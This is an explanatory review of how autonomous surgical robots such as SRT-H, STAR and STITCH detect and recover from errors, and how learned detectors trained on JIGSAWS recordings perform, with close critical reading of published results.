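# Self-correction in autonomous robotic surgery: how robots detect and recover from errors during an operation, and how reliable that is

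## What counts as an error, a correction and a recovery

Self-correction in autonomous robotic surgery is a robot's ability to detect and correct its own mistakes during an operation, without a surgeon at the controls. A video on the project page of *SRT-H* (2025), an experimental system from Johns Hopkins University, shows the robot doing this on a pig's gallbladder outside the animal's body. Removing a gallbladder involves using small clips to close the tubes that connect it to the rest of the body, then cutting those tubes. The robot moves its clip applier towards one of the tubes but overshoots and misses. One part of its software, which follows the camera images, then issues a corrective instruction in words, something like "move the left gripper closer to me". A second part turns the instruction into movement, and the applier goes back for the tube without anyone touching the controls.

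The overshoot is an *error*, an action or state that departs from what the task requires, whether or not it harms any tissue. Left alone, it would have led to a *failure*, because the clip would have closed on nothing, leaving the tube open and the task undone. A *correction* is a change of movement that the robot makes because it has detected the error, and a *recovery* is a return to a position from which it can still place the clip. A robot that adjusts its aim and misses again has made a correction without a recovery. If a surgeon then takes the controls and places the clip, the operation has recovered, but this does not count as a recovery by the robot.

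A *policy* is the program, now usually a neural network, that turns camera images and other inputs into movements. SRT-H learned its policy by *imitation learning*. People steered the robot through the task many times, and training adjusted the network until its movements resembled theirs, so no engineer had to write a rule for what an overshoot looks like.

### Who steers

Hospital patients today are unlikely to encounter such a machine. In routine robotic surgery on soft tissue, the surgeon sits at a console, watches a three-dimensional picture from a camera inside the body and uses controls to direct three or four mechanical arms beside the patient, which move small instruments. The US Food and Drug Administration's web page *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* describes the device as "not actually a robot" because it cannot operate without direct human control. The best-known example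 is Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci. Researchers who want a computer to control the instruments often use its laboratory version, the da Vinci Research Kit.

Surgeons and robots can divide the work in many ways, from the da Vinci to a machine that operates alone. A 2017 editorial in *Science Robotics* arranged these on a scale from 0 to 5, modelled on the levels for self-driving cars. The table uses the definitions in *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics* (Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues), which matched the levels to particular surgical actions. Neither that paper nor later reviews identified a working Level 4 system, so the table uses a hypothetical example from *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* (Rivero-Moreno, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024).

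| Level | What the robot does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Copies the surgeon's hand movements | da Vinci |
| 1, robot assistance | Guides or restrains the surgeon's movements, never takes over | Mako, for joint replacement |
| 2, task autonomy | Carries out one task to the surgeon's specification | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a water jet inside an outline that the surgeon sets |
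| 3, conditional autonomy | Plans a task, waits for the surgeon's approval, updates the plan as it works | STAR (Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot), which sews two ends of bowel together |
| 4, high autonomy | Plans and carries out a series of tasks while a surgeon supervises | None yet; a robot that located a tumour and removed it would qualify |
| 5, full autonomy | Operates with no human help | None |

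The borders between levels are less firm than a table makes them look. Attanasio and colleagues discuss an earlier form of STAR under Level 2, because a surgeon still had to draw the line of the suture. *At the cutting edge* (Khanna, Raison and colleagues, 2025) puts AquaBeam at Level 3 because the robot cuts without real-time control by the surgeon. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) reserves Level 3 for robots that generate a plan for the individual patient, and puts AquaBeam at Level 2. Lee and colleagues also start their scale at Level 1, which includes robots steered by a surgeon. Of the 49 robots they found that the FDA had cleared between 2015 and 2023, 42 were at Level 1, four at Level 2 and three at Level 3. Those three mill bone, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles, none of which is much like clipping a slippery tube.

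Attanasio and colleagues also distinguish automatic systems from autonomous ones, which may matter more for self-correction than the numbered levels. An *automatic* system makes small adjustments to its settings as conditions vary and fails when they vary too much, while an *autonomous* system can make a new plan. An automatic system can shift a needle slightly to follow tissue that has moved, but abandoning a bad approach to a tube and starting another requires something closer to replanning. Neither this distinction nor the levels measure safety. Lee and colleagues point out that risk depends on the procedure.

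SRT-H fits the scale badly. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) claims "step-level autonomy" for the robot, which is not one of the six levels. The word "step" comes from a different way of dividing up surgery. The robot performs a series of clips and cuts by itself, which sounds like Level 4, but the series is only one part of one operation.

### Steps, tasks and gestures

*Analysis of Executional and Procedural Errors in Dry-lab Robotic Surgery Experiments* (Hutchinson, Li and colleagues, 2021) sets out the usual hierarchy for describing an operation. An operation may contain several procedures. A procedure divides into steps, a step into tasks, a task into gestures, and a gesture into motions such as moving an instrument or closing its jaws. In gallbladder removal, clipping and cutting the tubes is a step. Placing a single clip might be called a task, and bringing the applier up to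 the tube a gesture. Errors can arise at any level and spread to the others. For example, a needle that sits crooked in the grasper makes the next stitch harder, and enough poor stitches spoil the suture.

Hutchinson and colleagues reviewed recordings of eight surgeons to study errors in individual gestures. The surgeons, some of them near-beginners with the robot, used a da Vinci to sew fabric and pass a needle through small rings. Bench work like this, without tissue, is called "dry lab" work. Two or three annotators watched every gesture and marked its faults.

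An *executional error* is a gesture done badly. The surgeon needs several tries to pick up the needle, holds it at the wrong angle, drops it, or moves an instrument out of the camera's view. The annotators found at least one such error in 345 of 750 suturing gestures and in 159 of 513 needle-passing gestures. These rates are high partly because they include instruments going out of view, which happened 154 times during suturing. Of those cases, 120 came from a single gesture, pulling the thread through, and the surgeons could not move the camera. Only six errors in the whole study were dropped needles. Pushing the needle sideways through the material instead of along its curve is more worrying, because it does little harm to fabric but may tear a patient's tissue.

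Under this rubric, the second approach of SRT-H's clip applier would count as a "multiple attempts" error. That seems right, because a correction does not erase the error before it. Errors also add time even when they do no other harm. In suturing, recordings with more executional errors tended to be longer (correlation 0.84).

A *procedural error* is a gesture left out, repeated or done out of order, although each gesture may be performed flawlessly. Cutting a tube before clipping it would be a clear example. Hutchinson and colleagues used a program to look for procedural errors. It compared recordings with a graph of the accepted sequences, in which arrows lead from each gesture to those that may follow it, and flagged every transition that had no arrow. It flagged at least one transition in 18 of 39 suturing recordings and 15 of 28 needle-passing recordings.

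In suturing, the self-described experts made eleven of these errors and the surgeons of intermediate experience made two, over ten recordings each. One expert repeatedly made the same unusual transition, which endangered nothing. Some of the errors identified by the graph are therefore personal style. An error in the sense defined above has to be a departure from what the task requires, and the customary order of gestures is only a rough guide to that. Programs that detect a robot's errors have the same problem, because someone has to decide which departures matter.

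### The loop from sensing to checking

Engineers who work on factory robots have thought about error recovery for longer than surgeons have. Itadera and Domae (2023), in *Motion Priority Optimization Framework toward Automated and Teleoperated Robot Cooperation*, divide error recovery into three stages: detection, diagnosis and recovery. The same scheme works for surgery if sensing is added at the start and a check at the end.

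The robot first needs data, which may be camera images, the positions of its own joints or, in some systems, the force on an instrument. Detection means judging from this data that something is wrong. The policy can do this itself, as in SRT-H, or a separate program, called a *monitor*, can watch the execution and raise an alarm. Diagnosis then identifies what has gone wrong, which matters because different errors call for different movements. In another of the SRT-H videos, the clip applier reaches for both tubes at once. Pushing further forward would help if the applier had stopped short, but here it would make things worse. After the diagnosis, the robot either corrects its movement or stops and passes control to the supervising surgeon, which is called a *handover*. The last stage is checking the result, because a correction can also fail.

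A learned policy need not have separate code for these stages. A network can go straight from images to a changed movement without producing an explicit description of the error, so a surgeon watching may find it hard to tell a correction from an aimless movement. SRT-H does at least output its corrections in words.

According to Itadera and Domae, recovery has been the hardest stage to automate. Detection and diagnosis mostly work on images and require no physical contact. Recovery requires the robot to handle objects in a state that nobody planned for, and existing controllers mostly cope with a few specific errors. When a factory robot drops a part, a person normally still has to stop the production cell, pick up the part and restart the line. This evidence comes from factories and may not apply exactly to surgery, but surgical recovery is unlikely to be easier, because soft tissue stretches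 and slips in ways that machine parts do not, and a surgeon cannot stop the patient's body the way a worker stops a production cell.

A little arithmetic shows how the stages depend on each other. Suppose that a gesture goes wrong with probability *e*, that the robot registers the error with probability *d*, and that, having registered it, the robot recovers with probability *r*. The gesture then ends badly with probability *e*(1 − *dr*). If the gestures are independent, a sequence of *n* of them ends well with probability

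(1 − *e*(1 − *dr*))ⁿ.

As an invented example, suppose a sequence has 20 gestures, each with a 5% chance of error, and *d* and *r* are both 90%. The whole sequence succeeds about 36% of the time without self-correction and about 83% of the time with it. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is optimistic because errors spread from one gesture to the next. It still helps explain why *SRT-H* focuses on recovery. Every task in a long procedure has to succeed, so the chance of failure grows with length, and *SRT-H* doubts that training can eliminate every mistake.

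### Errors that a robot can undo, and actions that it cannot

The formula's weak point is that it treats *r* as one number, when *r* depends on the type of error. In a missed grasp, which also appears among the SRT-H videos, the grasper closes beside the gallbladder. The gallbladder stays roughly where it was, so the robot can open the jaws and try again, and *r* may be high. A cut through the wrong duct is different. The duct that drains the gallbladder joins the main bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut, and the two are close enough together to confuse. If the robot cuts the main duct, none of its later movements can restore it, so *r* is zero and the formula reduces to *e*. The gesture then ends badly as often as the error occurs, however good the detection is.

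A step of this kind is an *irreversible action*, meaning one that the robot itself cannot undo. A surgeon may be able to repair a severed duct, so an alarm is useful even after the cut, but only a check made *before* the scissors close can improve the robot's own reliability. Surgeons already make such a check, called the "critical view of safety", in which they clear away the surrounding tissue until they can see clearly which structures lead into the gallbladder, and only then clip and cut. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidní robot poprvé odstranil žlučník živému praseti*, a Czech news report from 2026, describes it as the checkpoint that protects the bile ducts from injury.

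Many errors fall between a missed grasp and a wrong cut in severity, and some become more serious within seconds. A clip applier with both tubes between its jaws has done no damage yet, but once the jaws close, the clip is in the wrong place and the robot would need a way to remove it. Retrying can also cause harm, since each further grasp pulls on tissue that can bruise or tear. The SRT-H paper aims only to correct "small, non-critical mistakes", which is sensible provided that another safeguard prevents wrong cuts.

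### Phantoms, organs and living bodies

The strength of the evidence from a robot's recoveries depends on what it was operating on. A *phantom* is an artificial model, often made of silicone or plastic, that experimenters can make identical from one trial to the next. *Ex vivo* tests use real tissue outside the body, such as the pig gallbladders of SRT-H. Such tissue varies in shape and texture as organs in the body do, but it has no circulation and does not move with breathing. *In vivo* tests take place in a living animal or person.

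The difference matters here because some errors can only happen in a living body. In July 2026 a Californian university announced that a surgeon had removed the gallbladders of two living pigs by steering a humanoid robot from a console. The robot had no autonomy. In the second operation, according to Centrum.cz, some bile leaked and the liver bed bled, which the team treated with suction and cautery. A gallbladder on a bench cannot bleed like that. In one test of SRT-H, its developers added red dye to imitate blood. This is a fair test of whether a policy can cope with a reddened image, but it doesn't test whether the policy can stop a bleed.

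## Correction by measurement and preset rules

A robot can correct itself without learning anything, by repeatedly measuring one quantity, comparing it with the plan and moving to reduce the difference. Engineers call this *feedback control*, and a thermostat does the same with temperature. Surgical machines usually also halt if the difference exceeds a set limit, and a person then decides what happens next.

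As an invented example, take a drill that has to stay on a planned line through a patient's jaw. Ten times a second, the robot measures how far the drill is from the line and moves to remove half of that offset. It halts if the offset exceeds 2 mm. Now the patient's head shifts by 0.8 mm. The robot measures 0.8 mm, which is under the limit, and moves 0.4 mm. The next measurement is 0.4 mm, so it moves 0.2 mm. After three cycles, or about 0.3 seconds, only 0.1 mm is left. If the robot removes a share *g* of the offset in each cycle, a starting offset *x*₀ shrinks after *k* cycles to

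*x*ₖ = *x*₀(1 − *g*)ᵏ.

The robot removes only part of the measured offset at a time. This is slower than removing all of it at once, but it keeps the drill from following every jitter in the measurements. If the patient coughs and the next measured offset is 2.5 mm, the robot stops the drill.

The robot corrects only the offset it measures. If the marker on the patient's teeth has slipped sideways by 1 mm, the robot reduces the measured offset to zero, as designed, but the drill ends up 1 mm from the planned line. Further cycles do not help, because feedback corrects errors in movement but not in measurement.

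### Bones, eyes and teeth

Machines of this kind have operated on patients for decades. ROBODOC, a robot used in hip replacements, was first used in 1992, according to Rivero-Moreno and colleagues. It mills a cavity in the thighbone, or femur, to hold the metal stem of the artificial hip, following a plan based on a CT scan.

*Active Robotics for Total Hip Arthroplasty* describes the procedure with TSolution One, a later machine of the same family. The surgeon drives a 5 mm pin into the head of the femur and fixes the pin rigidly to the base of the robot. The surgeon then touches a series of points on the exposed bone with a probe, and the software matches these points to the CT model. This matching, called *registration*, is the robot's only means of locating the bone. A burr spinning at 80,000 revolutions per minute then mills for 5 to 15 minutes.

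During milling, a sensor on the femur called a bone motion monitor detects whether the bone has shifted relative to the robot. If it has, the robot stops milling and the surgeon has to register the bone again, because the old coordinates no longer fit.

Stopping is only safe if there is another way to finish, and for a hip the surgeon can complete the cavity by hand. In a randomised trial from 2003, 154 patients received a hip replacement either by hand or with ROBODOC. According to the summary *Robotic-assisted hip arthroplasty no better than manual implantation*, 18% of the attempted robotic implantations failed, and the surgeons had to convert them to manual ones. This figure does not measure how well the safety stop worked, because bone movement is only one possible reason for a conversion, but it does show that surgeons needed to be able to take over. Among the patients followed for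 two years, clinical scores did not differ significantly between the groups, although leg length and stem tilt were better in the robotic group just after surgery.

*Irregular rotation and shift of computer-assisted femoral stem implantation in THA* describes a cadaver experiment in which the experimenters moved the femur during the CT scan used for planning. According to the system's manual, the computer should have stopped the planning or given a warning. It did neither, and the robot prepared the bone from the distorted scan. The stem ended up rotated and shifted from its planned position. A motion monitor on the femur during milling could not have caught this, because by then the bone was still and the error was already in the plan. The experimenters proposed placing a second reference bar beside the patient during the scan so the software could detect movement.

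In laser surgery to correct vision, the laser reshapes the cornea with a long series of short pulses. Because the eye moves quickly, a camera follows the pupil and mirrors redirect the beam to match. The laser pauses if the eye moves out of range. No pulse can be undone, but each one removes very little tissue, and the system can check the eye's position between pulses. Dividing an irreversible action into many small ones lets the system correct its aim partway through, which it could not do during a single snip of the scissors.

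Dental implant robots use much the same method. *AI-driven perioperative risk stratification and complication management in craniomaxillofacial surgery* (Chen, Zou and Zheng, 2026) describes one that tracks small movements of the patient's head with infrared cameras as it drills and adjusts the drilling to the force it measures.

Liu, Lv and colleagues (2024), in *Case report and literature review*, used a robot of this type on a 60-year-old woman who had lost the outer wall of bone around a front tooth. The remaining bone on the palate side was about 5 mm wide and the implant was 3.3 mm wide, leaving 0.85 mm on each side if the implant was perfectly centred. The top and tip of the implant each ended up 0.42 mm from the plan, and its angle was off by 0.65°. They cite average errors for freehand placement of 1.3 mm at the top, 2.2 mm at the tip and 7.0°. Errors of that size could have pushed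 the implant out through the bone.

This compares one patient with averages from other studies, so it is weak evidence of how often the robot would do as well. It also cannot show how much the head tracking contributed, since a patient who lay perfectly still might have had the same result without it.

### STAR and the moving intestine

Bone and teeth are rigid, so the positions of a few points give the positions of all the others. Intestine stretches, swells and moves with every breath, so a plan that fitted one stitch may be out of date by the next. Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis*, tried to handle this mostly with measurement and rules. Their robot, STAR, worked through small openings in the abdomens of four living pigs and sewed together two cut ends of small bowel in each, a join called an *anastomosis*.

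A surgeon cut the bowel and suspended the two ends with temporary stitches. The team then placed small markers on the corners of the tissue, containing a dye that glows in near-infrared light, which a camera can detect through blood or a thin layer of tissue. One robot arm held the cameras and the other held a motorised suturing tool.

STAR first had to find a moment when the tissue was still. A neural network classified the tissue as moving or at rest from the last two seconds of marker positions. It was right in 91.5% of tests on phantom bowel and in 90% of 60 samples from the live pigs. A simpler program that compared successive camera frames was right at most 75.8% of the time on the phantom. STAR's sensing was partly learned, but preset rules determined what the robot did with the result.

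While the tissue was at rest, the robot built a three-dimensional image of it and proposed two plans for stitches spaced 3 mm apart. One plan had extra stitches at the corners, where leaks are hard to prevent. The software also estimated whether the tool would collide with the tissue, and the operator chose a plan.

The robot then timed its approach to arrive between breaths. If a breathing cycle lasts *T* seconds and the tool has to cover a distance *d* at average speed *v*, it should start at

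*t* = *nT* − *d*/*v*,

where *n* is the smallest whole number that puts the start in the future. At 14 breaths a minute, the rate in the phantom tests, *T* is about 4.29 seconds. Suppose that the tool is 30 mm away and moves at 10 mm per second, so that the journey takes 3 seconds. It should leave 1.29 seconds after the end of a breath. If the robot is only ready after 2 seconds, it has missed that start and waits until 5.57 seconds. Once in place, it fires the needle at the end of the following breath. The tissue then rests for 1.14 seconds and the needle needs 0.5 seconds, which leaves some margin for a timing error.

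After each stitch, the robot took another near-infrared image and compared the markers with their positions when the plan began. If any marker had moved more than 3 mm, it advised the operator to make a new plan, and otherwise to keep the old one. The threshold was 3 mm because a larger shift would exceed half the width of the tool's jaw, and the next stitch would probably miss. The robot detected the shift by itself and could calculate a new plan, but a person had to start the replanning and approve the result.

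When STAR's needle missed or failed to pass through both layers of bowel, the operator had to notice this on the screen, shift the tool slightly through the computer interface, and have the robot repeat the stitch. STAR could not detect the miss from its own measurements. Its force sensor sat at the opposite end of the instrument from the tip, where the pull of the thread mixes with the tool's weight and the pressure of the abdominal wall. Saeidi and colleagues count at least seven unknown forces but only six measurements, so the robot could not calculate the force at the tip. They planned to add a sensor at the tip to detect whether both layers were in the jaw before the needle fired.

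STAR placed 86 stitches across the four pigs, 66.3% of them correctly on the first attempt. The operator made 29 position adjustments, which do not count as corrections by the robot. The table also includes a fifth pig, which a surgeon sewed by hand with standard keyhole instruments.

| Animal | Stitches | Repositioned | Share | Leak pressure after one week (psi) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pig 1, STAR | 24 | 4 | 17% | 0.23 |
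| Pig 2, STAR | 17 | 7 | 41% | 0.12 |
| Pig 3, STAR | 24 | 11 | 46% | 1.2 |
| Pig 4, STAR | 21 | 7 | 33% | 1.2 |
| Pig 5, surgeon | 21 | 9 | 43% | 1.2 |

The surgeon also repositioned the needle often, so a second attempt is hardly a sign of bad surgery. The leak-test results in the last column are more worrying. The team pressurised the healed bowel to no more than 1.2 psi, to preserve the tissue for microscopy. Two of STAR's joins held to that limit, as the surgeon's did, but two leaked at much lower pressures, including the one that had needed the fewest adjustments. Four animals are too few to establish a pattern, but placing more stitches at the first attempt clearly does not guarantee a sound join.

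STAR did better on phantom bowel, where it placed 118 stitches with 20 adjustments, getting 83% right at the first attempt. The experimenters moved the phantom to imitate breathing and deformed it three times during each join. STAR made 0.17 extra attempts per stitch, compared with 0.44 for surgeons sewing the same phantoms with a da Vinci and 1.03 for surgeons using ordinary keyhole instruments. The counts measure slightly different things, since the surgeons' extra attempts were needles they inserted and immediately withdrew, while STAR's were adjustments by its operator. STAR also spaced its stitches more evenly than the surgeons did.

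Saeidi and colleagues' figure of more than 83% of the suturing completed autonomously by STAR comes from the phantom tests. In the live pigs, the operator also fine-tuned the robot's position before the first stitch and had to approve needle firing. The join took STAR 62 minutes on average, including about ten minutes of supervision, compared with 26 minutes for the surgeon.

Later descriptions can blur this division of labour. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* (Pescio, Marzola and colleagues, 2026) describes suturing studies in live animals with "vision-guided self-corrections". For STAR, that phrase fits the synchronisation with breathing and, more loosely, the replanning, but not the missed stitches.

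### STITCH and the programmed retry

A robot can retry a failed step itself if its designers give it a test for whether the first attempt worked. Hari, Kim and colleagues (2024) did this in *STITCH* with a da Vinci Research Kit at the University of California, Berkeley. The robot sewed a straight wound in a soft practice pad, called a phantom, with an ordinary curved needle and thread. For each stitch, the right gripper pushed the needle through the pad, and the left gripper pulled it out and passed it back to the right.

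The program checks two of these movements. After the left gripper pulls the needle, the program measures how far the needle's end has moved. If it has moved less than 2 cm, the gripper has presumably failed to pull the needle out, and the robot tries again, up to five times.

The second check comes when the right gripper takes the needle back. If the needle's orientation has not changed after the gripper closes, the program treats the grasp as a miss. The robot withdraws the gripper, shifts its aim sideways by a random distance of under 0.5 cm and tries again, also up to five times. (A later passage in the paper gives the trigger as a *changed* orientation, but the random shift only makes sense if the gripper has missed.) Repeating the same movement from the same wrong estimate would probably miss in the same place. A random shift gives the gripper a chance of hitting the needle without the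 program having to work out why it missed.

In 15 trials of up to six stitches each, STITCH completed an average of 2.93 stitches before an error it could not recover from. It never closed a whole wound unaided. Eight trials ended because the robot inserted the needle incorrectly, five because the needle stayed in the wound after the pull, and two because of the thread. None ended while the needle was passing between the grippers. STITCH does not retry insertions, and it performs them without visual feedback because the pad and the gripper hide much of the needle from the cameras.

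The trials cannot show how much the retries helped, because the two simpler systems that Hari and colleagues used for comparison also lacked other features, such as the movement that sweeps loose thread out of the way. The checks also depended on the cameras' estimate of the needle's position and orientation, which was accurate only 42% of the time. A threshold as coarse as 2 cm can tolerate some error, but a comparison of orientations is more sensitive to it, and a bad estimate could trigger a needless retry or hide a miss.

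In another 15 trials, the robot could ask a person for help up to twice. The person made a single movement to restore a safe starting position, then returned control to the robot. The average rose to 4.47 stitches, and three of the 15 wounds received all six.

*STITCH 2.0* (Hari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) improved the system mainly by preventing errors. Two grippers now work together to keep the thread in front of the needle, because the old sweep often let it spring back. Before touching the needle, the robot now also averages seven measurements of it, then refines the result with three more, provided they lie within three standard deviations of the average. This method, a form of *Kalman filter*, reduces the influence of jitter and stray readings. Together with other improvements to the image processing, it raised the accuracy of the needle estimate to 97.6%.

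| System | Human help allowed | Average stitches out of 6 | Planned stitches that closed the wound |
|---|---|---|---|
| STITCH | None | 2.93 | 22.3% |
| STITCH | Up to two interventions | 4.47 | 35.3% |
| STITCH 2.0 | None | 4.87 | 74.4% |
| STITCH 2.0 | One intervention | 5.53 | 87.8% |
| STITCH 2.0 | Up to two interventions | 6.00 | 100% |

Better measurement helped more here than a retry could have. Missed grasps ended five trials of the first system and none of the second. When the experimenters removed the filter and the refined estimate of the needle's tip, the second system missed six grasps. Even with both in place, it made 11 errors in 15 unaided trials, which implies that only four wounds received all six stitches without help.

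Five of the 11 errors were again bad insertions. Hari and colleagues attribute these mostly to inaccuracies of less than a millimetre in the gripper's position, which leave the needle's tip at the wrong height. The cables that drive the instruments make such inaccuracies hard to remove, even after calibration, so the robot can misplace a needle whose position it knows exactly.

The 100% in the last row is the combined result of the robot and its human supervisor. The supervisor watched each trial and, after judging that the robot could no longer recover, untangled the thread, straightened the needle or replaced one that the robot had dropped. Measuring also takes time. Each stitch took about 99 seconds, including about 63 seconds to estimate the needle's position, while a surgeon might need 5 to 10 seconds for the whole stitch.

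### Errors without a rule

Designers built each check in these machines to catch a particular error they had anticipated. The designers of the hip robots expected the bone to move, so they attached a motion monitor to it. Rivero-Moreno and colleagues point out that TSolution One cannot tell one type of tissue from another and only carries out its scheduled cuts. If a tendon lay in the path of the burr while the femur stayed still, the motion monitor would not raise an alarm, so the surgeon has to keep the tendon out of the way.

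Designers can add rules as they discover new errors. For example, thread tangled in the first version of STITCH, so STITCH 2.0 has a better way of moving it. But somebody has to see the error first, and an error does more harm in a patient than on a practice pad. The rules also depend on the test conditions. STITCH 2.0 assumes a straight, raised wound at right angles to the cameras and a thread that starts untangled. Its cameras stand outside the workspace, and the narrower spacing of the lenses in a surgical endoscope would make the depth measurements noisier. A wound that curves or lies flat might need different movements and limits.

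STAR needed twice as many operator adjustments per stitch in living pigs as in phantoms (0.34 versus 0.17). Saeidi and colleagues attribute the increase to several causes, including differences in the animals' size, gas leaking from the abdomen, a tool that bent against its entry port and tissue too swollen to fit into the jaw. The 3 mm rule doesn't directly cover any of these problems, because it is based only on how far the markers have moved.

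The proposed tool-tip sensor would let a future STAR detect an empty jaw and try again without the operator. If the tool had bent a few millimetres off course, a retry with a small shift might well succeed. But if swollen tissue kept the bowel out of the jaw, the sensor would give the same reading, and the robot could keep retrying without success.

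## Recognising errors from labelled examples

STAR's 3 mm limit and STITCH's 2 cm test work because an engineer knew beforehand which measurement would reveal the error. For many surgical errors, nobody has a comparable threshold. A surgeon watching a video can see that a needle is going through the tissue badly, but would struggle to give a numerical limit that separates a bad push from a good one. Engineers can instead have people mark the errors in a set of recordings, then train a neural network to reproduce the marks. The trained network then monitors new data and outputs a score for how likely an error is.

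Much of this work relies on JIGSAWS, a public set of recordings made with a da Vinci surgical robot. It contains the bench exercises in which Hutchinson and colleagues counted errors. The surgeons repeated each exercise up to five times, and the set includes video, instrument motion, and labels for where each gesture starts and ends. Other groups could then train models on the error labels from Hutchinson and colleagues' study.

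### From movement to error score

The input is usually *kinematic data*, a stream of numbers describing how each instrument moves. JIGSAWS contains 19 numbers per instrument, recorded 30 times a second: the position and orientation of the tip, its speed, and the angle of the jaws. Some detectors also use video, or use only video, and for these a network first reduces each image to a list of numbers.

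An error is hard to recognise from a single instant. Open jaws, for example, may be about to close on a needle or may have just dropped it. The program therefore scores a *sliding window*, typically the last two seconds, then moves the window forward by a second or so and scores it again, so each window overlaps with the last.

Many detectors identify which gesture the surgeon is performing, because the same movement can be right in one gesture and wrong in another. For example, the surgeon has to open the instrument's jaws at the end of a suture to let go of the thread, but opening them while carrying the needle would drop it.

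Yasar and Alemzadeh (2020), in *Real-Time Context-aware Detection of Unsafe Events in Robot-Assisted Surgery*, demonstrated this in a simulator, where a robot carried a block to a receptacle while they corrupted its commands. The robot usually dropped the block on the way if its jaws were forced wide open, and usually failed to release it if they were held too tightly shut near the end. Of 651 corrupted runs, 392 ended with a dropped block and 106 with the block still in the jaws.

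Once the program has identified the gesture, it passes the window to a network trained on good and bad examples of that gesture. The network returns a score between 0 and 1, and the monitor raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more errors but produces more false alarms.

### Detectors that identify the gesture first

Yasar and Alemzadeh built their 2020 detector this way, using only kinematic data. Their earlier version, in *Context-aware Monitoring in Robotic Surgery* (2019), used safety limits specific to each subtask, on a few trials by non-experts in a single exercise. The 2020 detector learned its limits from 39 JIGSAWS recordings of suturing, in which Yasar and Alemzadeh marked the errors themselves. It identified the gesture correctly 84.5% of the time.

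They scored its alarms with *F1*, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of errors that the detector catches:

F1 = 2 × correct alarms / (2 × correct alarms + false alarms + missed errors).

The gesture-aware system scored 0.76 on suturing, where 1 is a perfect score, compared with 0.72 for a single network that did not use gesture information. On the simulated block task, the gesture-aware system scored 0.88 and the single network scored 0.73.

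Performance varied widely between gestures, as measured by the area under the curve (AUC), which shows how well the scores separate bad examples from good ones. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. With the gesture boundaries supplied, the error networks did best on passing the needle between the hands and pulling the thread through, with an AUC of 0.93 for each. The common error in both was an instrument leaving the camera's view, which usually does little harm. The AUC was 0.70 for pushing the needle through the tissue, where a mistake could cause a tear, and 0.50 for positioning the needle beforehand.

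Yasar and Alemzadeh report average "reaction time windows" of 57 milliseconds for suturing and 1,693 milliseconds for the block task, both of which are delays in raising the alarm. The spread was wide, at about ±1.0 seconds for suturing and ±5.7 seconds for the block task. In suturing, the alarm came early for 44% of the erroneous gestures, which partly offsets the late alarms in the average. For pushing the needle, the delay averaged about 2.6 seconds.

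Even these figures only approximate *detection delay*, the time from the start of a failure to the alarm. Yasar and Alemzadeh labelled a whole gesture as erroneous even if the error happened halfway through, so for suturing they measured the delay from the start of the gesture.

Li, Hutchinson and Alemzadeh (2022), in *Runtime Detection of Executional Errors in Robot-Assisted Surgery*, tried to learn more from few examples by comparing windows in pairs, since a thousand examples yield hundreds of thousands of pairs. Their *Siamese network* consists of two identical networks, which process one window each, followed by a part that judges whether one of the two windows is erroneous. To check a new window, the program pairs it with every normal window in the training data and takes a majority vote of the results.

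The best version had a separate model for each gesture, trained on suturing and needle passing together, and reached an F1 of 0.95, compared with 0.87 for an ordinary network trained on the same data. The 0.95 is somewhat puzzling because it equals the highest of the five individual gesture scores, which range from 0.87 to 0.95, and an overall score would normally fall between the highest and the lowest.

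A larger reservation is that the gesture labels came from JIGSAWS, whereas a robot in use would have to recognise the gesture itself, and a wrong guess would send the window to the wrong error model. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the combined system for later work. Roodabeh, Li and Alemzadeh (2026) re-ran the Siamese method without gesture or task labels in *Real-Time Multimodal Activity-Aware Error Detection in Robot-Assisted Surgery* and obtained an F1 of 0.70. Li and colleagues report a computing time of about 15 milliseconds per window for the more accurate version, but no reaction time.

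### Adding video and written descriptions

Kinematic data describes only the instruments, so it cannot show whether the needle is bending the tissue or the thread has caught on something. Shao, Xu and colleagues (2024) therefore worked from video in *Think Step by Step*. Their method, *chain-of-gesture prompting*, also removes the need for someone to label the gestures in the recordings.

The method starts with 15 short sentences, each describing a surgeon performing a particular gesture. CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The detector compares these lists with the last 40 video frames, about eight seconds, to estimate which gestures the surgeon is performing. Another part of the detector checks for errors both frame by frame and in blocks of 16 frames. It uses two time scales because a slip may last only a moment, while a series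 of failed attempts can span several gestures.

On JIGSAWS the method reached an F1 of 0.746 for two-second windows, with 69.8% of windows classified correctly. These numbers mean little without knowing how common the errors were. If a share *p* of the windows contains an error, a detector that raises an alarm at every window catches all the errors, and a share *p* of its alarms is right. Its score is

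F1 = 2*p*/(1 + *p*).

Shao and colleagues tested chain-of-gesture prompting on five portions of the data, in which between 48% and 71% of the windows were erroneous. Its average F1 was less than 0.02 above the roughly 0.73 that a detector would have scored by labelling every window erroneous. Its accuracy is more convincing, since that detector would have classified only about 57% of the windows correctly.

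In 2026, Roodabeh and colleagues extended the idea with sentences that describe possible errors as well as gestures, in the form "a surgeon is [gesture] but [error]". One version of their detector also uses kinematic data alongside the video. They measured how much each component contributed on JIGSAWS.

| Input to the detector | F1 | Windows classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Video alone | 0.719 | 65.8% |
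| Video and gesture descriptions | 0.712 | 65.5% |
| Video and error descriptions | 0.733 | 67.5% |
| Video and combined gesture and error descriptions | 0.745 | 69.2% |
| The same, with kinematic data | 0.760 | 71.7% |

Describing what could go wrong helped, but naming the gesture alone did not. All the differences are small, however. The F1 scores of the versions with descriptions varied by about 0.05 between test portions, as much as the whole gain from the top of the table to the bottom.

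Roodabeh and colleagues also used SAR-RARP50, a set of recordings of surgeons suturing during real robotic prostate removals. They trained on 40 videos and tested on eight. The set has no kinematic data. It also has no list of the errors typical of each gesture, so they asked ChatGPT to match errors to gestures. The best version of their detector reached an F1 of 0.746, against 0.640 for SEDMamba, an earlier video-based detector. In one test video, their detector identified a needle slipping in a cluttered, bloody scene but missed the first error in the recording.

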